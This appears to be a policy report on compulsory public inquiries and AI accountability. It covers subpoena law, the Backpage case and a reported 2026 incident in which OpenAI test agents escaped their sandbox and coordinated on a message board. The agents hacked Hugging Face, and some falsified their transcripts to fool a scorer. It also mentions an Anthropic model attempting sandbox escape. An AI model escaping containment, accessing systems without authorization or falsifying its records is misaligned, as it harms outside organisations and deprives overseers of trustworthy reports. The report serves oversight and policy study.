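# Public Inquiries and AI Accountability: What Compulsory Investigation Can Uncover and Where It Fails

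## What a public inquiry is and what it can compel

A public inquiry officially investigates a matter of public concern and publishes its findings. Governments and legislatures have held inquiries into bank failures, air crashes, cigarettes and faulty accounting software, usually after something had gone wrong and while the organisation under suspicion still had most of the evidence. Unlike journalists and academics, many inquiries can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, with penalties for refusal.

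AI companies now hold evidence of this sort. A company that develops large AI models keeps unpublished test results, security incident logs, warnings from its own staff, and records of who approved a release and why. If its models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, it also has transcripts of what they wrote, reasoned and did. Outsiders see some of this material through voluntary disclosure and some through mandatory reporting, in which a law requires the company to routinely publish information or send it to an authority. They see a little more through third-party assessment, in which an outside body examines the company's models or records with its agreement. The company decides what to volunteer and whom to admit, and a reporting law covers only what its drafters thought to ask for in advance.

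Legislators had trouble getting reliable information through voluntary requests long before AI. The classic statement of the problem is in *McGrain v. Daugherty*, a 1927 U.S. Supreme Court ruling on whether the Senate could force a private citizen to testify. The Court observed that mere requests often fail and that "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete", and concluded that a legislature needs some means of compulsion. How much compulsion adds in practice is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of inquiry.

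### Kinds of inquiry

| Kind | Who starts it | What it can compel | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative investigation: a committee of elected members runs it | The committee, often its chair alone | Documents and sworn testimony in the US; in the UK, a summons with little behind it | Open hearings, and any document the committee chooses to publish |
| Statutory inquiry: an independent panel that government sets up under a law (royal commissions are the Australian form) | A minister or the cabinet | Documents, objects and testimony under oath | Most hearings and evidence, and a report |
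| Expert commission created by law | The legislature, by passing an act | Whatever that act allows, which may or may not include subpoenas | A report, sometimes hearings and an archive |
| Agency investigation | The agency | Documents and testimony, before any lawsuit | Little until the agency sues, settles or reports |
| Court discovery: the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents and testimony | Anyone with a legal claim that a judge allows to proceed | Documents and testimony relevant to the claim | What reaches the open court file or the trial |

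The bodies with the best access are often the ones that publish least. The Federal Trade Commission, the US regulator for consumer protection and competition, can serve a civil investigative demand, a subpoena-like order that comes before any lawsuit, and study the answers for years in private. Litigants can dig deeper still, but judges routinely let companies mark documents as confidential, and a settlement may end the case before a trial airs them. A congressional committee has fewer staff and less time, yet it can publish a document the day it arrives. (Accident investigation boards, which look for causes and leave blame to others, are permanent bodies with their own rules.)

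Every inquiry is also limited in what it may examine. A statutory inquiry is limited by its terms of reference, a written statement of its scope, and a committee by the subject matter its chamber has assigned to it. A narrow scope can prevent an inquiry from examining a question, however strong its power to compel evidence.

### How Congress issues a subpoena and enforces it

The US Constitution contains no clause on congressional investigations. The Supreme Court inferred Congress's power to conduct them in *McGrain*. The Senate was examining the conduct of a former attorney general, Harry Daugherty, and summoned his brother Mally, a banker. When Mally refused to come, the Senate sent an officer to arrest him. The Court sided with the Senate, reasoning that the power to inquire, and to enforce that inquiry, is an essential aid to making laws.

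Congress's power to compel evidence exists to aid legislation, and that purpose limits it. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an investigation must further a legitimate task of Congress, and that Congress may not expose people merely for the sake of exposure. The working test, from *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), is whether Congress could legislate on the subject. A committee also may not use a subpoena to try somebody for a crime. *Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP* (2020) restates all of these limits. A committee that asked an AI company for its safety test results would easily satisfy them, since Congress could plainly write a law on testing. A committee that set out to prove a named executive guilty of fraud would have a weaker legal case, though a careful chair can often present the same questions as research for a bill.

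A chamber of Congress delegates authority to sign subpoenas to its committees, which often delegate it to one person. In a court filing, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2016) explained that a 2015 Senate resolution authorised it "or its Chairman" to demand witnesses and papers. Many House committees let the chair sign alone, while some Senate committees require the chair to get the senior minority member's consent or win a vote.

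The majority party holds the committee chair and most of the seats, so the minority cannot issue a subpoena on its own. It can write letters, as members did to AI companies in 2026, but the recipients can decline to answer. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 but stay in the minority until January 3, 2027. Two days after the election, the law firm Morrison Foerster told companies in a client alert, *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), that the incoming chairs could already send letters and requests to preserve records. It said subpoenas were likely early in the new year, once committees had organised and adopted their rules.

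A person who refuses a valid subpoena risks contempt, the offence of defying a lawful demand for evidence from a legislature, court or inquiry. Congress can respond to a refusal in three ways, but none is both quick and certain.

Criminal referral relies on an 1857 statute that makes refusal a misdemeanour. If the committee and then the full chamber vote for referral, the case goes to the federal prosecutor in Washington. The Justice Department may then decline to prosecute. Even if it wins a conviction, the defendant can serve the sentence without producing the documents.

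In a civil suit, Congress asks a judge to order compliance, and a recipient who disobeys the order faces penalties that can continue until the documents arrive. A 1978 statute lets the Senate bring these suits. Point of Order's *Senate Enforcement Action against Backpage CEO* (2016), a post on a congressional law blog, sets out the steps: the committee reports a contempt resolution, the Senate adopts a resolution directing its lawyers to sue, and they file in federal court. The statute does not cover the House, which has to authorise its own suits and persuade a court to hear them. The main weakness of civil suits is delay, because House subpoenas lapse when each two-year Congress ends and a determined opponent can use up much of that period on appeals.

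Under its inherent contempt power, a chamber of Congress can order its own officer to arrest a witness without involving a prosecutor or judge, as the Senate did with Mally Daugherty. Garvey (2019) called this power "long-dormant" in *Congressional Subpoenas*, a study for Congress's research service. Neither chamber has used it since the 1930s, and the Senate seems unlikely to jail the head of a large AI company.

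Most companies comply anyway, at least in part. Inside Political Law's *The Senate's District Court Win in the Backpage Subpoena Fight* (2016) says few private firms can bear the publicity of a contempt proceeding. Companies also have no easy way to test a subpoena beforehand, because *Eastland* bars suits against the committee itself. A recipient generally has to refuse to comply before it can contest the subpoena in court. But when someone else holds the records, the person or company under investigation can sue to stop the holder from complying. Donald Trump sued to stop an accounting firm and two banks from complying with House subpoenas, and the lawyer John Eastman sued to keep a university from handing over his emails. An AI company whose records are held by an auditor or a cloud provider might try the same.

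### What companies and their staff can withhold

Privilege, the legal right to withhold certain material such as a lawyer's advice, does not protect trade secrets from Congress. A company that wants to protect its training methods has to bargain for redactions, a closed reading room or a promise of confidentiality, and it has little recourse if the committee changes its mind. Morrison Foerster advised clients to assume that anything they give Congress will become public. Agencies work under tighter rules because federal law makes it a crime for their officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the other side to keep trade secrets confidential.

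Lawyer-client privilege is more contested. Courts and agencies respect it, but congressional committees do not consider themselves bound by it because it comes from judge-made law, not the Constitution. Each committee decides whether to recognise it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries*, another law firm's guide. The Supreme Court remarked in *Mazars* that people who receive congressional subpoenas "have long been understood to retain" such privileges, but this was an aside, since nobody in the case had claimed lawyer-client privilege. Courts have had few chances to settle the point. Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Information in Congressional Investigations* attributes this to committees' tight deadlines, which usually lead both sides to prefer a deal to a lawsuit.

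Legal privilege matters for AI incidents because a company can ask outside lawyers to run its internal review, and their memos and interview notes may then be privileged. The underlying facts are not privileged, and a transcript or server log that existed before the lawyers were hired does not become privileged because they read it. An investigator therefore does better to ask for the raw records than for the company's account of them.

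The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals. A corporation cannot invoke it, and an employee who holds corporate records cannot invoke it to withhold them. The employee can still refuse to answer questions. Congress may respond by granting immunity, as Fisher notes in a chapter on committee subpoenas. For a committee witness, this requires a two-thirds vote of the committee and a court order. It can also undermine a later prosecution, because prosecutors must show that none of their evidence came from the immunised testimony. In a serious case, investigators are therefore likely to get the company's emails but no testimony from the people who could explain them.

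After *Mazars*, the ordinary test still governs a congressional demand for an AI company's records. The case arose when three House committees subpoenaed Trump's personal financial records while he was president. The Supreme Court rejected both the president's demand that the House show a "demonstrated, specific need" and the House's view that the ordinary test was enough. It told the lower courts to examine such subpoenas more closely, asking among other things whether Congress could get the information elsewhere and whether it had asked for more than it needed. The Court's reason was that the president and Congress are rival branches of government, which does not apply to an AI company.

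### The Senate against Backpage, 2015–2017

Backpage.com was a large classified advertising website with a section for "adult" services. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that traffickers were using the site to sell minors, and wanted to know how the company screened its ads. Most of the dates come from Judge Tatel's appeals court opinion in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Carl Ferrer* (2017), which ended the dispute.

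In April 2015 the subcommittee first asked Backpage to explain its screening procedures. The company sent its general counsel for an interview but did not answer the follow-up questions. The subcommittee issued a subpoena on July 7. Backpage replied that it was too broad and violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. On October 1 the subcommittee withdrew that subpoena and issued a new one to the chief executive, Carl Ferrer, for eight categories of records, due on October 23.

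On November 13, a day after an extended deadline, Backpage delivered about 16,800 pages. More than 16,300 of them were its past responses to police subpoenas, and its lawyer said it could supply over five million more pages of the same. On the three most important requests, which concerned how Backpage reviewed ads and accounts, the subcommittee had 65 pages by the time it sued, 21 of which were already public. Ferrer objected to making a full search and gave no list of what the company was withholding. He failed to appear at a hearing on November 19.

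The full committee voted 15–0 for enforcement on February 29, 2016, and the Senate agreed by 96–0 on March 17. The Senate's lawyers filed suit on March 29, and on August 5 the district court ordered Ferrer to comply within ten days. The judge could not narrow the subpoena because the Senate's statute removes a court's usual authority to modify or quash one, according to the ruling excerpted in the Levin Center's *Backpage.com Case Key Excerpts from 2016 District Court Opinion Upholding Subpoena* (2020). Ferrer asked three courts in turn to suspend the order. The Supreme Court refused on September 13, and Ferrer produced about 110,000 pages that day.

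So the inquiry got very little on the central questions from a subpoena alone, and a great deal once it had a court order that no higher court would suspend. The first large production of documents came fourteen months after the first subpoena, even though the Senate was unanimous and few politicians wanted to defend the target. An AI company with a better reputation and allies in both parties could probably hold out longer if it chose to, though it would also have more to lose from the publicity.

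Ferrer turned over the remaining unprivileged documents in late November. On January 10, 2017, the subcommittee held its last hearing, published its report with some of the company's documents attached, and closed the investigation. According to *They did not turn away ads selling children*, from Senator Claire McCaskill's office, Ferrer and the other executives invoked the Fifth Amendment and refused to answer questions.

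The subcommittee never received one batch of papers, which Ferrer claimed were protected by lawyer-client privilege. The district court ruled that the claim came too late, but the appeals court let Ferrer keep the papers while it considered the matter. By the time the appeals court decided, on May 16, 2017, the subcommittee had finished its work and no longer wanted them. The court dismissed the case and set aside the lower court's rulings, which left the privilege question open, as Inside Political Law's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Major Case Concerning Attorney-Client Privilege, Congressional Investigations* (2017) pointed out.

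Ferrer had also asked the court to make the subcommittee return or destroy the documents it had received. Tatel wrote that a court might well order a federal agency to do this, but that the separation of powers forbids it to give Congress such an order. A subpoena recipient who wants an appeal must therefore refuse to comply, be held in contempt and appeal from there. This is risky for a company with trade secrets, because no judge can order a committee to return documents once it has them.

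### The United Kingdom

In Britain, a minister decides whether to hold a statutory inquiry under the *Inquiries Act 2005* and sets its terms of reference. The Bloody Sunday Inquiry did much to prompt the Act. It was still running when Parliament passed the law, and it eventually took 12 years and cost £192 million. One of the Act's aims was to control the length and cost of inquiries. According to Local Government Lawyer, a trade publication, there was significant concern at the time about how much power the minister would have. That power matters because the minister's own department may be among those at fault.

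Under section 21 of the *Inquiries Act 2005*, an inquiry's chair can order a person to give evidence, to produce documents, or to produce "any other thing" for inspection, examination or testing. That wording might cover a copy of an AI model, though Parliament presumably had physical objects in mind. In its explanatory notes to the Act, the government predicted that chairs would seldom need the power, because most people comply with an informal request. A formal notice can also help a willing witness, such as an employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement and wants the protection of being legally required to give evidence.

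The recipient of a notice can ask the chair to cancel it because compliance is impossible or the demand is unreasonable, as the law firm Kingsley Napley explains. Section 22 preserves the privileges a witness would have in a civil court, including lawyer-client privilege, so a British inquiry has less power to demand privileged material than a congressional committee claims to have. A witness cannot withhold information from the inquiry because it is a commercial secret, but the chair or the minister can restrict its publication.

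Section 35 makes it a crime to ignore a notice without reasonable excuse, or to hide, alter or destroy relevant evidence. The penalty is a fine or less than a year in prison. Section 36 lets the chair send the matter to the High Court (in Scotland, the Court of Session), which can enforce the notice as if the dispute had arisen in its own proceedings. Kingsley Napley cites Johnny Mercer, a former minister who could have faced jail for repeatedly refusing to name sources to the inquiry into British special forces in Afghanistan. These powers work much less well against a company whose records and managers are abroad, as those of most leading AI developers are.

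Section 2 forbids the panel to rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, but the panel must not hold back merely because readers might infer liability from the facts it finds. A British inquiry can therefore say who knew what and when, but must leave punishment and compensation to the courts.

Select committees, the investigating committees of the House of Commons, have much weaker powers. They can summon people and papers, but Parliament has no effective penalty for those who stay away. Dominic Cummings, who directed the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, refused to appear before one, and the House found him in contempt and reprimanded him. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them?* concluded that the episode had destroyed the belief in the committees' power on which that power depended. The Independent's *Rich and powerful witnesses should not be able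 to avoid giving evidence* recalled that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook declined a summons in 2018.

The Commons Privileges Committee proposed a remedy in 2021 and revised it in 2022. The revised draft bill would have let the Speaker issue a summons backed by up to six months in prison, down from two years in the first version, according to UK Parliament's *Privileges Committee publish further report on select committee powers following consultation*. The proposal was deliberately modest, requiring people to attend and bring their papers but not to answer questions. It was still a draft when that Parliament ended in May 2024.

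### Three questions for any inquiry

An inquiry's formal powers are a poor guide to its results, and inquiries differ greatly in setting, so it helps to ask the same three questions of each. What did it obtain that was not already public, and how? What changed afterwards, and did the inquiry cause the change? What did it fail to do?

The new material in the Backpage inquiry was the company's internal records on how it handled its ads, which it handed over under a court order. The page count would be a misleading measure of what the inquiry obtained, because most of the early delivery was padding.

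It is harder to establish what the investigation caused. Backpage shut sections of its site within hours of the report's release, which is strong evidence that the report prompted the closure. In 2018 Congress passed a law that exposed websites to liability for facilitating sex trafficking, and federal authorities seized Backpage. By then victims and state prosecutors had been pursuing the company for years, so the subcommittee was only partly responsible for these outcomes.

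The subcommittee never got the privileged documents or any answers from the executives, and the appeals court vacated the ruling that might have helped the next committee.

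## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: what OpenAI disclosed and what stayed closed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had given them a test of hacking skill and turned off its usual cyber safeguards to measure what the agents could do. The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

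No law required OpenAI to tell the public about the incident, but it published a notice, gave a conference talk, wrote a long report and let in outside reviewers. The incident is therefore a good test of how much an AI company that is trying to be open will reveal without a subpoena, and what it will still withhold.

### How the facts came out

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion, on July 16, but it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own network on July 19. On July 20 OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI published its notice on July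 21.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the July notice attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and "an even more capable pre-release model". In August, OpenAI described the pre-release model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. Most readers of the July notice would have assumed that OpenAI planned to release it.

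Hugging Face published its own technical account on July 29, and OpenAI staff gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a 91-page report. Forlini (2026) compared the two reports for Fortune in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

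The table sets the main events against the dates on which the public learned of them, as far as the published accounts show.

| Event | When it happened | When and how it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in training begin leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI service that supplies software packages | Mid-May | August 5, OpenAI's talk |
| An OpenAI team observes an agent using this message board and reaching the internet without permission | About May 26 | August 26, OpenAI's report |
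| A security alert leads staff to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | June 27 | August 26, OpenAI's report |
| The package service fails, and staff find that an intruder has taken administrator control of it | July 4–5 | August 26, OpenAI's report |
| OpenAI applies fixes and resumes the hacking tests | July 5–7 | August 26, OpenAI's report |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16, Hugging Face; July 21, OpenAI, as the work of its own models |
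| About 1,200 agents use a new message board, some 700 join the attack, and some falsify parts of their own records | July 8–13 | August 26, METR and Redwood's report |
| Agents get deeper into OpenAI's own systems | July 19 | August 5, OpenAI's talk |

The public learned of the attack within days, but did not learn until late August of the warnings OpenAI had received beforehand. Those warnings then dominated the coverage, as in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The models in the test ran without the guardrails on OpenAI's commercial products, which the company reported would have detected the behaviour as unsafe.

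OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the June 27 alert, since few outsiders would have known if it had been left out. But its account is vague about the decisions people made. OpenAI says "on-call response staff" advised continuing the test, but does not say what they knew or whether anyone senior reviewed the decision. It says that after the July 5 alert, the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response. It does not explain why the team that had seen the message board in May failed to get word to those leaders, or whether the team tried.

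Forlini noted that OpenAI also left out the prompt it gave the agents, any code, and the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's account was a few pages shorter but contained code and evidence from its systems.

OpenAI may also be able to withhold a good deal of material even from a court. Its report mentions outside lawyers and "third-party experts retained to assist counsel", including the security firm CrowdStrike. Lawyer-client privilege may cover CrowdStrike's written conclusions, though not the logs and transcripts they are based on.

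### The terms of the outside review

The METR and Redwood report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood and took part under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29. The original plan was for two days at its offices, but they worked there for six: two at the end of July, then August 5–6 and August 15–16.

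OpenAI set the period under review, June 26 to July 13. It told the reviewers that it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to the package service on June 26 and the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The agreement did not let the reviewers check the claim about June 26. Nearly all their data dated from July 7 or later.

They had seven questions to answer: which models took part and whether OpenAI was using them for anything besides testing; what instructions the agents received; what the agents did and in what order; how they reasoned; whether they hid their actions; how they worked together; and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour.

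Everything else was out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, and how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. The reviewers also had to leave aside three topics that METR had itself proposed for investigations of this kind, in a post dated the day before the agreement: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

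METR and Redwood took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, a benefit they valued at about $400,000. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, one for each agent's run, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

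The agreement allowed the reviewers to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in their private report to the company, and removed some context on how the main model was trained and used. The reviewers state at the front of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

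### What the reviewers learned from asking for more

The reviewers' account of their three visits shows how much depended on getting complete records. On the first visit OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day. On August 3 the reviewers proposed collecting a much broader set of data, but said they could go ahead without it if they stated the limitation clearly. OpenAI preferred to go ahead without it because collecting the data would take substantial extra time.

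On the second visit, the reviewers checked how complete their evidence was. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They then searched their transcripts for the agent that had written each of the 15 and found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the reviewers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had, selected by a simple search they could verify. A new check suggested that agents in the enlarged set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board.

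On that third visit, the reviewers discovered that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. If the reviewers had stopped in early August, they would have published an account based on less than a third of the activity and missed one of their most important findings. OpenAI was not necessarily hiding anything. Its staff had picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, a natural way to start, and its understanding of the incident was still changing. But the company had no duty to supply the rest. It did so after learning that the reviewers would publish the gap as a limitation, which probably gave the reviewers some leverage.

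Several things remained beyond them:

- They found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small and obvious tests, mostly aimed at fooling the automated scorer, and the reviewers could not rule out subtler ones that they had missed.
- Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity.
- They do not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12.
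- They took OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction.
- They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and checking its claims was out of scope.

There was also too much evidence for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the reviewers delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case an analysis agent failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive. The reviewers saw no outright lies but were "not confident" that they would have caught them. A parliamentary committee or a royal commission would face the same problem with less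 technical skill, and might have to use some company's model.

### The dispute over scope

Critics accepted most of the reviewers' findings but objected that the reviewers had agreed not to examine some matters. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the reviewers had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organisational failures. Calvin said it remained an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". Mission Local pointed out that the review covered an 18-day period, although OpenAI had acknowledged irregular activity as early as May.

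The review period's end date also mattered because it excluded a later episode. On July 19, six days after the period closed, agents in a separate test regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service and then reached its cloud systems. OpenAI disclosed in its own report that the agents ran on a model from the same family as Astra, which it was about to release to customers, though it described the agents' model as distinct from Astra and differently trained. The reviewers had no transcripts of this episode, and no outsider has published an independent account of what the model did.

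OpenAI brought the reviewers in while its own investigation was still running, invited them back twice and gave them much more data than it had first planned. They called the company "very forthcoming" and the exercise an excellent precedent. In a footnote, they disclosed that they knew the review might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive conclusions.

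All this is good reason to trust the report on how the agents behaved. It does not address Calvin's complaint, which was about the people at OpenAI, and a longer visit on the same terms would not have either. The footnote suggests an advantage of compulsory inquiries, since an investigator with a subpoena does not have to worry about losing future access.

### Further incidents in September

More incidents came to light after the August reports, which had left the impression that the public had a nearly complete account. Reuters soon tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which its agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. On September 24 and 25, the public learned that OpenAI agents had breached an Australian government website, leaked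 53 images from ChatGPT users, and tried to hack other sites, including some belonging to the US government. Some of this information came from OpenAI and some from reporters and outside researchers.

*Scoop*, an Axios article (Mills, 2026), reported on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure came from unnamed sources. It covers both internal testing and real-world use, and includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some of the tests were adversarial, meaning the company was trying to make the model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Most of the incidents so far were not known to have caused harm outside the company.

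Companies also run these tests hundreds of thousands of times or more, so even a low rate of incidents produces a large total. Mills cited a document Anthropic had published about its Opus 5.5 model, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where escape was the only way to complete the task. Readers can therefore learn little from the headline number about how much danger the public was in. They would learn much more from a breakdown by severity and by whether anyone outside the company was affected, but neither company has published one for these incidents.

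OpenAI told Axios that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face case the most severe the company had seen, and admitted that its ongoing review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Outsiders cannot check his claim about severity without the company's records.

### Why California's reporting law did not apply

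California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, the largest and most capable ones. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent threat to the public, according to a summary by Brookings, a think tank.

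Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly committee on August 10 that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The statutory definition, which the law firm O'Melveny quotes in part, covers unauthorised access only if it is to the developer's own model and a person is hurt or killed. Loss of control over a model also has to cause death or injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour.

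The state did not take up one possible argument, that the exclusion should not apply because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking and not deception. METR and Redwood's finding that the agents seldom tried to deceive people would count against that argument.

Legislators chose this threshold in 2025, when they weakened a provision on reporting hacks so that it applied only where there was physical harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered this incident. OpenAI opposed that bill, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen Senate Bill 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

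There is no public sign that OpenAI filed an incident report under the law. A spokesperson said only that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. The public could not have obtained a report anyway, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), legislators and the governor may see them, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a report on the incidents reported to it. Under the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, the office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. Those exceptions could cover most of the interesting facts in a case like this one.

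The largest developers have a separate duty that fits the incident better. They must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The bill text, hosted by the law firm Sidley, lets developers submit these summaries confidentially. OpenAI may therefore have given California information about its research models that the public has never seen.

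Developers must also publish some of their risk assessments, and compliance is in doubt here too. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A month earlier Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, had said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

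Other jurisdictions may not do much better. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. The bill as it stood in September 2025 required a report even when there was only a potential for serious harm, which would have made it much broader than California's law. No regulator has yet had to decide how the final wording applies to an internal test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the European Union's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

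This result is odd because developers test their most capable models before release, often with safeguards off. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's law as a first step and says the state must ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. Lowering the threshold would be simple, but the company would still be writing the report about itself.

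### Anthropic's risk report and the embedded assessors

Outside reviewers can sometimes see what a company withholds but are not free to repeat it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in a published report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against its intentions was low as of July 2026. METR examined that argument in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, 2026.

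METR's best guess was that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report alone would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, which is central to the safety case. Because METR was able to say so, they now know the direction of the error, but they still cannot judge its size or whether METR read the examples correctly.

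Both companies have since given outsiders a more permanent role. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights.

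OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

These arrangements fix some of what went wrong in August. People already inside when an incident begins do not have to negotiate entry afterwards, and they may notice for themselves that a set of transcripts is incomplete. But the comparison with bank examiners is limited, because a bank examiner works for a government agency with legal authority over the bank, and the bank cannot send the examiner home. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them. The agreements do not require employees to answer questions under oath, and METR now depends on the goodwill of two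 competing companies whose conduct it is supposed to assess.

### What remains undisclosed

Investigations by Senator Josh Hawley and the Federal Trade Commission may bring out some of the missing information. The published accounts leave out:

- what the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May reported, and to whom
- what on-call staff knew on June 27 when they advised that the test could continue, and who approved restarting the tests on July 7
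- the full prompt OpenAI gave the agents
- how OpenAI trained the model behind most of the attack
- the transcripts themselves, apart from short excerpts, and any outside analysis of those from May, June and July 19
- the name of a third company, "Organization 1" in OpenAI's report, whose service the agents used to store files during the attack
- the written findings of CrowdStrike and OpenAI's outside lawyers
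- any summaries of internal risk that OpenAI sent to California
- the examples Anthropic withheld from its public risk report
- how many of the tens of thousands of incidents reported in September affected anyone outside the companies, and how badly

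## Official demands for AI company records in 2026

Between August and December 2026, members of Congress, California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded records or testimony from AI companies. Some of their questions concerned matters OpenAI had left out of its account of the Hugging Face incident, such as why testing continued after the first warnings. A court can enforce only some of these demands, so the companies could ignore the others.

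| Who asked | When | Recipient | If the recipient refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Democrats, then in the minority | August 10 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Nothing |
| Senator Josh Hawley, a subcommittee chair | September 10 | OpenAI | Hawley can seek a subpoena |
| Three House committee chairmen | November 12 | Two Nvidia executives | A subpoena, which the chairmen expressly threatened |
| California's attorney general | Early autumn | OpenAI | A state court can order compliance |
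| FTC | October 14 and 26 | OpenAI, Anthropic and unnamed others | A federal court can order compliance |

### Letters from the House minority

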